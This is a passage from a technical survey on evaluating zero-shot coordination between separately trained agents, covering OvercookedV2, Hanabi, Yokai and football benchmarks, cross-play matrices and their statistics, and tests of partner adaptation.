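- **Grounded coordination** extends the Cat-Dog game over a whole episode. The informed cook can invent a signal, such as leaving an ingredient on a counter, or pay to press a button that shows its partner the recipe. With a stranger, the button is the safe choice.
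- **Test-time protocol formation** has no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. The informed cook can try a signal, see how its partner interprets it, and reuse it if the dish was right. Strangers have to build their convention during the game.
- **Demo cook** has neither the button nor the feedback. One cook shows the recipe by starting to make it, and the other has to infer the dish from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot.

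Gessler and colleagues tried four training methods: self-play, state augmentation, *Other-Play* and *Fictitious Co-Play*. Other-Play here swaps the labels of the two ingredients at random for each agent during training, so a signal such as "an onion on the counter means broccoli soup" stops working reliably if it depends on a particular label. Fictitious Co-Play trains one agent with a population of self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them. Each cell gives the average self-play return, then the cross-play return.

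| Kitchen | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded, Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-time, Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-time, Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo cook, Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
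| Demo cook, Wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

The self-play agents' cross-play average was below zero in four of the six kitchens, which is worse than the score of a team that never delivers anything. Other-Play improved on self-play in all six, but mostly by bringing negative scores close to zero. Fictitious Co-Play had small gaps between its self-play and cross-play scores, largely because its agents also scored poorly with their own copies. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger population might have helped.

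These baselines are no longer the state of the art, since Chirra and colleagues have beaten them in every kitchen with coding agents.

The six kitchens differ in what they can test. In the simpler demo cook kitchen, state augmentation cut the difference between self-play and cross-play from 136 points to 58, so unfamiliar states seem to cause much of the difference there. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) used only this kitchen from OvercookedV2. The kitchen suits the paper's question of whether agents can learn from what a partner attends to, but it can't show whether they could agree on a new signal.

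### Hanabi, Yokai and football

Hanabi mainly tests whether players can work out what a partner believes and intends. For years it was also the main test of cross-play, but it is now too easy for that purpose. Other-Play originally scored 24.06 in self-play and 22.07 in cross-play, and a large entropy bonus has since almost closed the gap between them.

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto et al., 2026) proposed another card game, Yokai, as a harder alternative. In its smaller version, nine cards in three colours lie face down, and the players must group them by colour without talking. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places one on a face-down card.

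In Yokai, a hint card can show several colours, and a player may put it on a card whose colour it doesn't show, whereas Hanabi's hints are always true. Yokai players must also track cards that move around the table, while Hanabi players only have to follow a few positions in each hand.

Any player can end the game early instead of looking at cards. If the colours are grouped correctly, the team gets 5 points for each hint card still face down, 2 for each one turned over but not placed, and 1 for each correct hint. It loses 1 point for each wrong hint. Two players have four hint cards, so a win that uses all of them correctly earns 4 points, while stopping sooner can earn up to 20. If the colours aren't grouped correctly, the team gets nothing or loses points. A player therefore has to judge when it has learned enough from its partner's moves to end the game.

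Self-play agents ended the game early and won 89% of the time with their own copies, but only 18% of the time with agents from other runs. When they stopped early with an unfamiliar partner, they were right only half the time. This shows that the agents misjudged the situation rather than just playing too cautiously, which the return alone would not reveal.

A task can also be too hard. In the original 16-card version of Yokai, Ruhdorfer and colleagues' self-play agents scored zero even when paired with copies of themselves, so the test could not show whether unfamiliar partners made coordination worse. The researchers recommend the nine-card version, with a memory aid that keeps showing players the cards they have already seen. Coding agents have since outperformed the trained agents in both versions.

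Google Research Football tests movement and timing in a larger team. Wang and colleagues used a drill in which three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. On their scale, where 1 means doing as well as an agent trained for the same partners, self-play scored 0.20 and the other six methods scored between 0.66 and 0.81. The drill clearly separates self-play from the other methods, but most of those methods' confidence intervals overlap.

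| Game | What it mainly tests | Length of an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | Inferring what a partner means by a hint | No fixed length; up to about 70 turns for two players with a perfect score |
| Yokai, nine cards | Tracking beliefs about moving cards and deciding when to stop | At most 32, 40 or 48 timesteps with two, three or four players |
| Football drill | Passing and positioning against opponents | At most 400 timesteps in the standard settings, but it ends with a goal or a lost ball |

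The number of timesteps can be a misleading measure of a game's length. A full turn in Yokai takes four timesteps, so in a 32-step game each of the two players gets only four turns. The football drill is a single attack. Neither leaves much time for a partnership to start well and then fail. In 400 timesteps of Overcooked, a good pair in Cramped Room delivers about 13 soups, and the partners could get stuck on any of them. Of these games, Overcooked is the most natural choice for testing sustained coordination, followed by Hanabi.

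### Why one environment isn't enough

Methods that do well in one game can do poorly in another. Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that in Hanabi, a large entropy bonus works best, followed by off-belief learning (the method that solved the Cat-Dog game) and then Other-Play. In two-player Yokai, Other-Play had the highest cross-play score at 4.8, followed by the entropy bonus at 4.1 and off-belief learning at 2.8 at most. The entropy bonus's score had a standard error of 0.8, so Other-Play's lead over it is uncertain. But Other-Play scored well above off-belief learning, the reverse of their order in Hanabi.

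Other-Play's results suggest why success in one game may not carry over to another. In Hanabi, it is enough to shuffle the colours during training. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues did only that in Yokai, the cross-play score fell to 2.1. Rotating the table for each player brought it back to 4.8, with or without colour shuffling. Testing the method only in Hanabi would have given no reason to consider rotation.

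Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) note in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that agents trained on a single task don't generalise even to very similar ones. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024) criticises the usual practice of testing agents in the kitchen where they trained, because it limits the strategies they can encounter. Changing the kitchen and changing the partner test different things, so an evaluator should vary them separately before combining them.

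The main argument against using several environments is the computing time. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 176 agents to play Yokai for *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, and each training run took up to nine hours of computing. They used only one game for this reason, and left open whether their findings hold in others.

Even a small set of tasks would help if it were varied. In Counter Circuit, partners can obstruct each other over 400 timesteps. A test-time kitchen from OvercookedV2 requires them to agree on a signal as they play, and nine-card Yokai tests what they infer from each other's moves. An agent that does well in only one of these may have learned to handle that game's particular difficulty. Averaging the three scores would hide that the agent did well in only one game, so it is better to keep them separate.

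## Measuring whether coordination lasts and whether the agent adapts

Once the task is settled, the evaluator has to decide what to record besides the average return.

### What the total return leaves out

Suppose two pairs each play for 400 timesteps and deliver six soups, for a return of 120. The steady pair delivers a soup every 60 timesteps. The other pair works twice as fast, delivers its sixth soup at timestep 190, and then gets stuck until time runs out.

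| | Steady pair | Stalled pair |
|---|---|---|
| Timesteps of the deliveries | 60, 120, 180, 240, 300, 360 | 40, 70, 100, 130, 160, 190 |
| Return | 120 | 120 |
| Deliveries in each 100 timesteps | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 0, 0 |
| Longest time without a delivery | 60 | 210 |

The deliveries per 100 timesteps make the stall obvious. But the steady pair's counts also vary, although its pace never changes. With so few soups, the count can change noticeably depending on which side of a boundary a delivery falls, so a drop from two to one in a single game means little.

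The longest time without a delivery has to include the wait for the first soup and the time after the last one. If an evaluator measured only the gaps between deliveries, the steady pair would get 60 and the stalled pair 30, so the stalled pair would look better.

Deliveries are also a late sign of progress. The evaluator can see more clearly where the work stopped by recording onions going into pots and soups going onto plates as well. A pair that fills every pot and then delivers nothing probably has a problem with plates or with the route to the serving area.

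Averaging over many games can hide the stalls again. If pairs deliver half as many soups on average in the last 100 timesteps as before, every pair may have slowed down, or half of them may have stopped completely. The share of games with no delivery in that period would show which happened.

### Why a short test can't vouch for a long task

A simple model shows how much the length of the game matters. Suppose that at every timestep, a working pair has the same small chance *p* of getting stuck for good. The chance that it is still working after *T* timesteps is

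*S*(*T*) = (1 − *p*)^*T*.

With *p* = 0.2%, the pair is still working after 400 timesteps in about 45% of games and after 1,200 timesteps in about 9%. On average, the pair works for about 275 timesteps of a 400-timestep game and 454 of a 1,200-timestep game, so tripling the length of the game raises the expected return by only about 65%.

A perfect record in short games is weak evidence that coordination will last in longer ones. Suppose a pair plays 20 games of 400 timesteps and never stalls. If the true risk of stalling were 0.037% per timestep, the pair would still have a 5% chance of achieving that record, yet about 36% of 1,200-timestep games would stall. The 20 games also have to differ from each other. In the original Overcooked kitchens, two agents that never act at random would play the same game 20 times.

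The model is only an illustration, and its assumption of a constant risk is probably too optimistic. For example, plates left on counters pile up slowly, so the risk may be close to zero for the first 500 timesteps and then climb, and a 400-timestep test would miss that increase entirely.

Results from language models show how badly an extrapolation can fail. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had 11 language models cook 30 dishes at six levels of difficulty. One agent, Bob, has the recipe, pot and oven, while the other, Alice, has the ingredients, dishes, chopping board and blender. They talk in plain English, pass things across a counter, and have 1.5 times as long as the fastest possible solution takes.

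If every collaborative action were equally likely to fail, the success rate at level 1 could be used to predict the success rates at the other levels. The table shows these predictions for GPT-4o.

| Level | Collaborative actions needed | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (starting point) | 94% |
| 2 | 5 | 86% | 86% |
| 3 | 7 | 81% | 68% |
| 4 | 9 | 76% | 34% |

The prediction is right for level 2 but far too high by level 4. At level 5, which takes at least 12 such actions, the prediction is at most 69%, but GPT-4o completed only 2% of games. DeepSeek-R1, the best model in the study, completed all 100 games at levels 1 and 2 but only 30% of those at level 6. Both models are old, so the shape of the decline matters more here than the scores.

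The harder levels have more complicated recipes as well as longer tasks. Human pairs succeeded in at least 90% of games at every level, even with only ten seconds to talk and decide at each step, so the long tasks were feasible.

Sun and colleagues ran a further experiment to separate the effect of an action's position in the recipe from its difficulty. They took five actions that Bob has to request in order, from picking up an ingredient to placing the cut pieces on the counter, and tested four models on each action in situations sampled from recorded games. All four were reliable on the first action and got worse on later ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B increasingly made requests too early or repeated ones that Alice had already fulfilled. Giving each action its own line in the recipe didn't stop the decline. But when the researchers moved a later action to the top of the recipe, the models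 handled it about as well as the original first action.

The models could evidently request each action but often lost track of where they were. There is nothing to keep track of at the first step, so an evaluator who tested each action on its own, at the start of a task, would have missed the problem.

### Comparing early and late play

The first soup always takes longer than it would later in the game, because the cooks start with empty pots. Later, one cook can refill a pot while the other delivers a soup. The first 100 timesteps therefore understate how fast a pair can work, and comparing later play with them may hide a moderate slowdown.

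The end of the game has the opposite problem. A soup still cooking at timestep 400 earns nothing, even though the pair has done most of the work. An agent that can see the clock may also sensibly stop filling pots it won't have time to empty.

There are a few ways around this:

- Compare periods from the middle of the game, such as timesteps 101–200 and 201–300.
- Let the game run past the last timestep that counts, without telling the agents where that is.
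- Compare each period with the same period of games in which the agent plays with its own copy. Those games have the same empty pots and the same final whistle.

If 100 timesteps without a delivery count as a stall, the evaluator can't detect a stall that begins at timestep 350 of a 400-timestep game. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and their solution also works here. For each period, the evaluator divides the number of pairs that stalled by the number that were still working and under observation when the period began. Unlike the average return, these rates show whether the risk of a stall grows over the game.

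In some tasks, even a good pair should score poorly at first. In OvercookedV2's test-time kitchens, where coding agents can now build conventions during play, strangers can expect some early wrong guesses that lower their score. If the score then climbs, that is a sign that they have worked out a signal.

### Measuring how the pair works together

Deliveries over time show that a pair has slowed down, but finding out why requires measures of how the pair works together. Any one of these measures can be misleading on its own.

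**Collisions.** Kang and colleagues count blocked attempts to move and divide them by the number of deliveries. In their games with people, the agents with the fewest collisions per delivery also got the best ratings for teamwork. But this measure can differ widely between games that are equally stuck. If the two cooks in the stalled pair from the first table push against each other for the last 210 timesteps, with one blocked move per timestep, they have 35 collisions per delivery. If they stand still instead, they may have none. A pair that delivers nothing has no score, so the worst games can drop out of the average. Reporting blocked moves per 100 timesteps alongside the deliveries would avoid both problems.

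**Redundant actions.** Sun and colleagues compare what each agent did with a list of the steps that lead to the dish. Their *trajectory efficiency score* is

TES = (1 + β²)*D* / (*m* + β²*n*),

where *m* is the number of steps on the list, *n* is the number of actions the agent took, and *D* is how many of the listed steps it completed in order, counting from the first. They set β to 0.95. An agent that completes a five-step list without waste scores 1. With five useless actions added, it scores 0.68. If it does the first three steps and then puts an egg on the counter instead of the chopped tofu, it scores 0.6.

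When several sequences work, the researchers score the agent against the one that fits best, but they acknowledge that nobody can list every working sequence in a complicated environment. A useful action missing from the list counts as waste, so a cook who clears a partner's abandoned egg off the counter would get a lower score.

**Responses to requests.** Sun and colleagues also score requests and responses separately, by whether each moves the task forward. Most of the models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding than at asking. Response time is another natural measure, but averaging it can favor an agent that ignores most of its partner's requests. An agent that answers only two requests out of ten, each in five timesteps, has an average of five. An agent that answers all ten in about 12 timesteps each has a slower average, although it is the better partner. The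 share of requests fulfilled within a fixed time, such as 20 timesteps, is a fairer measure.

A quick response isn't always a good one, either. In one recorded game, Bob asked Alice to cut a pumpkin but forgot to ask her to put it on the chopping board first. Alice added the missing step. An agent that followed the request literally would have been faster but failed.

**Useful signals.** A signal is useful if it improves what the partner does. The partner might have done the same thing without it, so the evaluator can replay the situation with the signal removed or replaced and see whether the partner acts differently. The number of signals is a poor measure of coordination, because two cooks with a settled routine hardly need any.

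*Beyond Task Success* (2026) applies measures of this kind to Collab-Overcooked. It adds kitchens in which either agent could finish the dish alone, so the only reason to work together is to save time. Across three families of language models, teams with high success rates often coordinated badly. Their agents took redundant actions and met their partners' requests late or not at all. They also relied on a verifier, a program that catches invalid actions, but the success rate doesn't reflect how many corrections a dish needed.

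The results depended strongly on which model played which role, so an average over all pairings could hide a combination that works poorly. Prompting the models to reason about what their partner believes and intends improved some measures but didn't reliably remove the failures.

Trained agents can also score well without cooperating much. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) counts *constructive interdependencies*, in which one player's action makes a partner's later action possible, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The object must also eventually contribute to the goal, not just go back and forth. In Counter Circuit, agents trained by two methods, COLE and HSP, both earned 120 points when paired with their own copies, but the COLE pair averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the HSP pair 1.8.

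That difference doesn't make the HSP pair worse at the task. When Biswas and colleagues added a training reward for these hand-overs, agents made more of them, but their task reward stayed about the same. Hand-overs show how a pair divides the work, and whether they help depends on the kitchen. Hand-overs that one cook keeps offering and the other never accepts are more worrying.

### Adapting and having one policy that suits everyone

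An agent adapts to its partner if its actions in a given situation depend on what that partner did earlier, and this helps the team. An agent can do well with many partners without adapting, by following a routine that happens to suit most of them.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game that separates whether coordination lasts from whether the agent adapts. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. Bob either guesses the number, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong, or quits the round for 0 points. He then learns the answer. They play 16 rounds, and each Alice has her own code.

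If all the codes are equally likely, a Bob who ignores earlier rounds is right a quarter of the time and loses half a point per guess on average. His best choice is to quit every round, which earns nothing with any Alice. A Bob who quits only the first time he sees each letter, and afterwards guesses the number it stood for, earns about 12 points. This second Bob also follows a single fixed policy, but his policy uses what he remembers about his partner.

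The difference is harder to see in a kitchen. In *PECAN*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained an agent that receives an estimate of its partner's skill (low, medium or high). They compared it with an agent trained by MEP, which learns one policy for a diverse population of partners. In Cramped Room, a person deliberately blocked the way to the onions on the right. The MEP agent stood still until the person moved, while the PECAN agent turned around and took onions from the left. In Asymmetric Advantages, the MEP agent took 89% of its soups from one pot, while the PECAN agent used both pots and served almost twice as many soups.

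Lou and colleagues present both cases as evidence that the agent adapts. But PECAN updates its estimate of the partner only at the start of each episode, so the estimate can't have changed when the person stepped in the way. The agent may have learned a policy that goes left when the right is blocked and takes soup from whichever pot is ready. Such a policy is valuable and would have prevented several of the stalls described in earlier sections, but it doesn't require the agent to learn anything about the person.

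### Removing or falsifying what the agent knows

A more direct test is to interfere with the agent's information about its partner. Lou and colleagues did this in Asymmetric Advantages with a proxy human as the partner. They replaced the PECAN agent's estimate of its partner with a random one, or with a label identifying the partner as a copy of itself. The score dropped considerably in both cases and was very poor with the copy label. They also trained a version that never received an estimate, which did no better than MEP overall.

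The agent's behaviour clearly depends on the label, and a wrong label does harm. There is weaker evidence that the agent can tell partners apart, because the test used only one type of partner. An agent that always assumed "medium skill", for example, might have done just as well. The label for the agent's own copy is also an extreme case, since the estimator only chooses between the three skill levels. A stronger test would use several partners who call for different labels, and compare the agent's own estimates with the best single label for everyone and with labels swapped between partners. If the agent's own estimates didn't beat the best single label, estimating would add no benefit.

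The opposite approach is to give the agent *better* information. An evaluator can compare an agent that has to work out its partner's type with one that is told the type, and with a generalist that uses one policy for everyone:

share of the benefit captured = (*J*_infer − *J*_generalist) / (*J*_told − *J*_generalist).

If the generalist earns 140, the agent that is told earns 200 and the one that infers earns 170, then inference has achieved half of the possible gain. If the generalist earns about as much as the agent that is told, the differences between partners have little effect on earnings, so the task can't test adaptation.

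Ni and colleagues built an agent for which this comparison makes sense. Their method, TBS, works as follows:

1. Train ten pairs of agents by self-play, with random extra rewards so that they develop different habits.
2. Group together the pairs that do well in cross-play with each other.
3. Train one specialist for each group.
4. Train a model for each group that predicts a partner's next high-level move, such as fetching an onion, and another model on all the groups together.
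5. During play, find the group whose model agrees best with the general one, and use that group's specialist.

The tests paired TBS with ten new partners, trained separately in the same way, for games of 400 timesteps in seven kitchens. TBS matched or beat a generalist trained with the same ten pairs in six of the seven kitchens when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when their view was restricted. Versions that couldn't choose a specialist to suit the partner did worse, so having specialists wasn't enough on its own. Scores also generally fell when the agent could reconsider its choice less often.

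Ni and colleagues use an "oracle" as the upper limit. The oracle is the agent that trained with the partner, rather than one that has been told the partner's type, so it also shares the partner's private conventions. It isn't always the best teammate, though. Some pairs scored higher in cross-play than in self-play, so the researchers had to cap their measure of similarity.

They also measured how often each method chose the same action as the oracle. TBS did so more often than every other method except CBPR, yet TBS had a higher average return than CBPR. Matching the oracle is therefore an imperfect guide to performance. Two routes around a counter can be equally good, and the oracle's choice may not be sensible in a position it would never have reached with its usual partner.

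A restricted view makes it harder for an agent to know what its partner is doing. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, trained an agent to estimate where an unseen partner is, what they will do next, and what they tend to do. With 12 unfamiliar partners, it earned 249 points in an open layout, compared with 166 for the next best method, and 25 compared with 24 in another layout, labelled FC. The method also trains the agent with a more varied set of partners, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much the estimates contributed. Feeding the agent false estimates, as Lou and colleagues did, would help separate their effect from that of the more varied training partners.

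### Changing the partner during a game

An agent that has adapted to one partner should also detect when that partner is replaced. An evaluator can swap the partner at timestep 200 and measure how far the pace drops and how long it takes to recover.

This would be a demanding test for TBS, which adds up its evidence about the partner over the whole game. Suppose the old partner provided 200 timesteps of evidence for one specialist, and the new partner provides equally strong evidence per timestep for another. The totals would not be equal until another 200 timesteps had passed, when the game is over. If the agent used only the last 50 timesteps, it would switch after about 25.

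Ni and colleagues found that longer memories generally gave higher scores, but the partners in their tests kept the same policy throughout. A test with constant partners favours an agent that decides slowly and then sticks to its decision. If partners change strategy, as people often do, the ranking could reverse.

A swap disturbs the game in other ways, so the test needs two controls. In the first, the evaluator replaces the partner with an identical copy that has no memory of the game, to measure how much the interruption itself hurts performance. In the second, the new partner starts from the same position with a fresh copy of the agent, which has no habits to unlearn. If that pair also does poorly, the likely cause is the state of the kitchen, which the new partner may never have seen in training.

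### Comparing first and later games

Some agents need more than one episode to adapt to a partner. PECAN's policy stays fixed, but its estimate of a partner improves as it collects more episodes with them. Evaluations of such agents should report the first episode separately, because an average over ten episodes mostly measures how the agent plays with a partner it already knows.

An agent that improves over several games with the same partner may have learned about that partner, or it may have become better at the kitchen in general. The natural comparison is an agent that plays the same number of games with a different partner each time. If that agent improves just as much, knowing the partner made no difference.

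*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) applies a similar idea to language. In its games, two players repeatedly describe pictures to each other. Human pairs usually replace their long descriptions with short names that depend on their earlier exchanges. AI agents also come to use the same labels as their partners, but they don't become more efficient. The paper compares real pairs with artificial ones, whose members didn't play together. If the artificial pairs agree on labels as much as the real ones do, the agreement comes from a vocabulary that suits the task rather than from anything the partners built together.

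### Which partner did the adapting

A pair may improve only because the agent's partner has adapted. People who played with Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents learned to stay out of a corner that the agents kept using, which would have raised the score without any change in the agents.

The simplest solution is to hold one side fixed. If the partner's policy doesn't depend on earlier moves, any adjustment must come from the agent. If the agent has no memory and the team still improves with practice, the improvement comes from the partner.

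Biswas and colleagues paired agents with a scripted partner. In Counter Circuit, this partner kept putting onions on the central counter for the agent to collect. Agents trained by MEP failed to take up 76% of these offers, compared with 89% for COLE and 100% for both HSP and Fictitious Co-Play. All four methods train agents with a varied population so that they can work with unfamiliar partners. With human partners, the agents again left most of the offers in this kitchen unused, but the teams still scored points because a person whose onions stay on the counter can carry the next ones to the pot.

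The set of partners should include some that adapt, because an agent that passes every test with a scripted partner can still get stuck when both sides adapt at once. Two cooks in Coordination Ring, for example, could keep blocking each other if each reacts to the other's last move, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side.

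## Pairing agents that were trained separately

The easiest unfamiliar partner to obtain is another agent trained with the same method but a different random seed. The evaluator already has the code and doesn't need to recruit people or build other kinds of agent. Hu and colleagues used such pairings in Hanabi as an easy first check on whether agents might work with humans. According to Chirra and colleagues, researchers still mainly use the resulting inter-seed score to compare methods for zero-shot coordination.

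### The cross-play matrix

For a two-player game, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train the method *S* times, changing only the random seed. Each run produces a policy for each of the two seats.
2. Stop all training. Pair player 1 from run *i* with player 2 from run *j*, for every *i* and *j*, and let each pair play many games.
3. Write the average return in row *i* and column *j* of a table, so that *M*_*ij* = *J*(π¹_*i*, π²_*j*).
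4. Average the diagonal cells, where each run plays with itself, and then average all the other cells.

The results are

SP = (1/*S*) Σ *M*_*ii*,

XP = (1/(*S*(*S* − 1))) Σ *M*_*ij* over all *i* ≠ *j*,

gap = SP − XP.

Each pair of different runs fills two cells, one for each seating, and the pair's return is the average of those cells. Both seatings are necessary because the seats can involve different jobs, as in Forced Coordination, and an agent may be a good partner in only one seat.

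Suppose three runs, A, B and C, produce this matrix:

| Player 1 | Player 2 from A | Player 2 from B | Player 2 from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From A** | 200 | 185 | 40 |
| **From B** | 175 | 180 | 10 |
| **From C** | 0 | 10 | 190 |

The self-play returns are 200, 180 and 190, which average 190. The cross-play returns are 180 for A with B, 20 for A with C, and 10 for B with C. They average 70, so the gap is 120.

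The cross-play average is 70, but no pair scores near that. A and B work together about as well as they do with their own copies, while C fails with both. The averages and the gap would be the same if all six cross-play cells contained 70, but then every pair would be mediocre. A developer would look for different faults in these two cases and needs the full matrix to tell them apart. Gessler and colleagues published their full matrix for Counter Circuit, where most pairs of ordinary self-play agents did poorly or failed completely.

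The matrix also shows how much one agent can lower the average score. Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with each method and reported the average cross-play score both with and without the worst agent. For one method, leaving out that agent raised the average from 17.65 to 21.09 out of 25. The agent was in 11 of the 66 pairs, so it must have averaged only about half a point with the other agents.

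A developer could reasonably use the matrix to find such an agent and release a better one. But the chosen agent's score in the same matrix is too high, because luck helped it get chosen. The same is true of the score of a training setting chosen for its cross-play results. To deal with this, Forkel and colleagues picked the best entropy bonus for Hanabi, then trained four new agents and reported their results.

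An evaluator who uses too few training runs can miss a problem altogether. If a game has two equally likely conventions, three runs will all learn the same one a quarter of the time, and the evaluator will measure no gap. With eight runs, this happens less than 1% of the time.

In larger teams, every member can come from a different training run, which makes failure more likely. Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with a low entropy bonus. These agents scored above 24 in self-play at every team size, but their cross-play score fell from 15.45 with two players to 3.57 with three and 0.31 with four.

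### When a small gap means little

A small gap doesn't show that agents play well. Two agents that never move have a gap of zero, and less extreme cases are easier to overlook. In the simpler demo cook kitchen of OvercookedV2, ranking the methods by gap would put Fictitious Co-Play (21 points) ahead of state augmentation (58 points), although the Fictitious Co-Play agents delivered almost no soups.

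Agents can also agree on a poor solution. Forkel and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose one of three options and score only if they match. Matching on either of the first two options is worth 3 points, and matching on the third is worth 2. With a large enough entropy bonus, the agents in every training run learn to choose the first two options equally often. Any two agents then match half the time and score 1.5 points on average, whether or not they come from the same run. The gap between same-run and cross-run pairs is zero, but both would have scored 2 points by always choosing the third option.

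The cross-play return is therefore the better score for comparing methods. The gap helps explain a low cross-play return by showing whether the agents also do badly with copies of themselves.

### Why the pairs are not independent

Eight training runs make 28 pairs of agents, but an evaluator can pick at most four of those pairs without using a run twice. If one agent is bad at the game, all seven of its pairs do worse, and those results reflect one bad training run rather than seven separate failures.

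The usual calculation does not account for this. It divides the standard deviation of all the cross-play cells by the square root of the number of cells, as if each cell were a separate experiment. The average is unbiased, but its *standard error*, which measures how much the average would vary if the researchers repeated the training, usually comes out too small.

How much the standard error is underestimated depends on why the scores differ. Suppose some agents are better partners than others, so that a pair's score is a constant plus one contribution from each agent. With eight runs, treating the 28 pair averages as independent makes the standard error about a third of its correct size. Counting each pair's two seatings as separate results makes it less than a quarter. But in a game like Cat-Dog, with two equally common conventions, knowing that A clashes with B doesn't help predict whether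 A clashes with C, so treating the 28 pair averages as independent gives about the right standard error. An evaluator rarely knows in advance which case applies.

Forkel and colleagues avoid the problem by using each run only once. For a two-player game, they train 2*m* agents and divide them into *m* pairs that have no run in common. Each pair plays in both seatings and gets one score, XP_*j*. The estimates are

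μ̂ = (1/*m*) Σ XP_*j*,

σ̂² = (1/(*m* − 1)) Σ (XP_*j* − μ̂)²,

standard error = σ̂/√*m*.

If eight runs form four pairs that score 180, 20, 170 and 30, the average is 100 and the standard error is 43. A 95% confidence interval, using the *t*-distribution because the sample is so small, runs from about −38 to 238. This interval is too wide to be of much use, but eight runs with such varied results don't justify a much stronger conclusion.

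Wolski and colleagues adopted this method and give another reason for it. One of their setups produced three weak agents out of eight, and they worry that these would appear in a disproportionate number of pairs if every agent played every other. Weak agents would appear in 18 of those 28 pairs, or 64%. If the eight agents were instead divided at random into four pairs, weak agents would appear in two or three of them, which also averages 64%. Using each run once makes the interval more accurate, but it doesn't reduce the effect of weak agents on the average.

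It also leaves most of the matrix unused. A standard alternative is to average over all pairs, then recompute the average leaving out one run at a time, and calculate the standard error from how much the average changes. This treats the training run as the unit of evidence.

Playing more games doesn't make up for testing too few agents per method. *Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) had 128 Hanabi agents play almost 41 million games and reported standard errors of 0.02 points or less. Those errors measure the uncertainty from the luck of the cards for that particular set of agents. One method was represented by only five agents, and the games can't show how a sixth would have played.

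Forkel and colleagues could simulate 5,000 games of Hanabi in about a quarter of a second, but a single two-player training run took more than 40 hours. They therefore used the usual calculation for their main Hanabi results, partly to match earlier papers. With four runs, their own method would have had only two pairs to work with. They describe their improvement on the previous best cross-play score, from 24.30 to 24.45, as apparently significant.

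### How Other-Play uses symmetries

Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues proposed for improving cross-play, relies on the *symmetries* of a game. A symmetry is a way of relabelling the states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the ten-lever game, swapping any two of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9-point lever is not, because it changes the rewards.

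Ordinary self-play looks for the policy with the highest *J*(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises

*J*_OP(π) = E[*J*(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after relabelling. If both players have learned to pull the third lever, the relabelling moves the partner's choice to any of the nine, so they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both have learned to pull the 0.9 lever, no relabelling can separate them, and they always earn 0.9.

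The program draws a new relabelling for each agent at the start of every training game. In Hanabi, it shuffles the colours, so one player's red may be the other's blue. A code such as "a red hint means play the newest card" then stops working reliably. Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to an existing self-play method called SAD (Simplified Action Decoder). The cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32, while the self-play score stayed close to 24. They also tested SAD agents that were trained to predict whether each of their own cards was playable. Those agents scored 17.65 in cross-play without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

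Shuffling the colours removes only the conventions that depend on a particular colour. Hu and colleagues found an agent that used *any* colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling doesn't remove this convention, and a partner from another training run may not share it. The developer also has to know the game's symmetries in advance.

Treutlein and colleagues found a deeper problem. In their two-round game, each player pulls one of two levers each round, and the team gains 1 point if they match and loses 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees what the other did. Since nothing distinguishes the levers, both players choose at random in the first round and match half the time. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching.

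Repeating and switching both earn half a point on average, and Other-Play does not favor either plan. If one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail in the second round after matching in the first, so they lose half a point on average. In the experiments, separate Other-Play runs learned each plan about equally often.

Treutlein and colleagues then added a tie-breaker. Each run trained up to 32 policies, assigned each a number using a randomly generated function, and kept the one with the highest number. Every run used the same function, so the policies they kept were usually compatible, and cross-play scores came close to the best possible.

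They considered this solution unsatisfactory because the shared function is an arbitrary convention agreed beforehand. An inter-seed test can't detect this convention, since every run uses the same code. In the extreme case, a program with the hard-coded rule "on means cat" would get a perfect inter-seed score in the Cat-Dog game but fail with half of all outside partners. Treutlein and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter setting, in which developers may share the general idea of a training method but not their code, parameters or random seeds.

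### Testing different implementations of one method

The natural test of that proposal is to give several teams a description of a method, have each team write its own program, and pair the resulting agents. This would be very expensive, so Wolski and colleagues (August 2026) simulated it. They used Other-Play in Yokai, the card game about tracking moving cards, and varied details that a description might leave open.

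The researchers started with three types of neural network and two sizes of entropy bonus. They then varied settings such as the number of layers, the starting weights, whether the learning rate fell during training, and how strongly the program limited each update. This gave 22 implementations, each trained with eight seeds, producing 176 policies. They discarded the 11 implementations whose average self-play score was below 5, because they could learn little about coordination by pairing incompetent agents.

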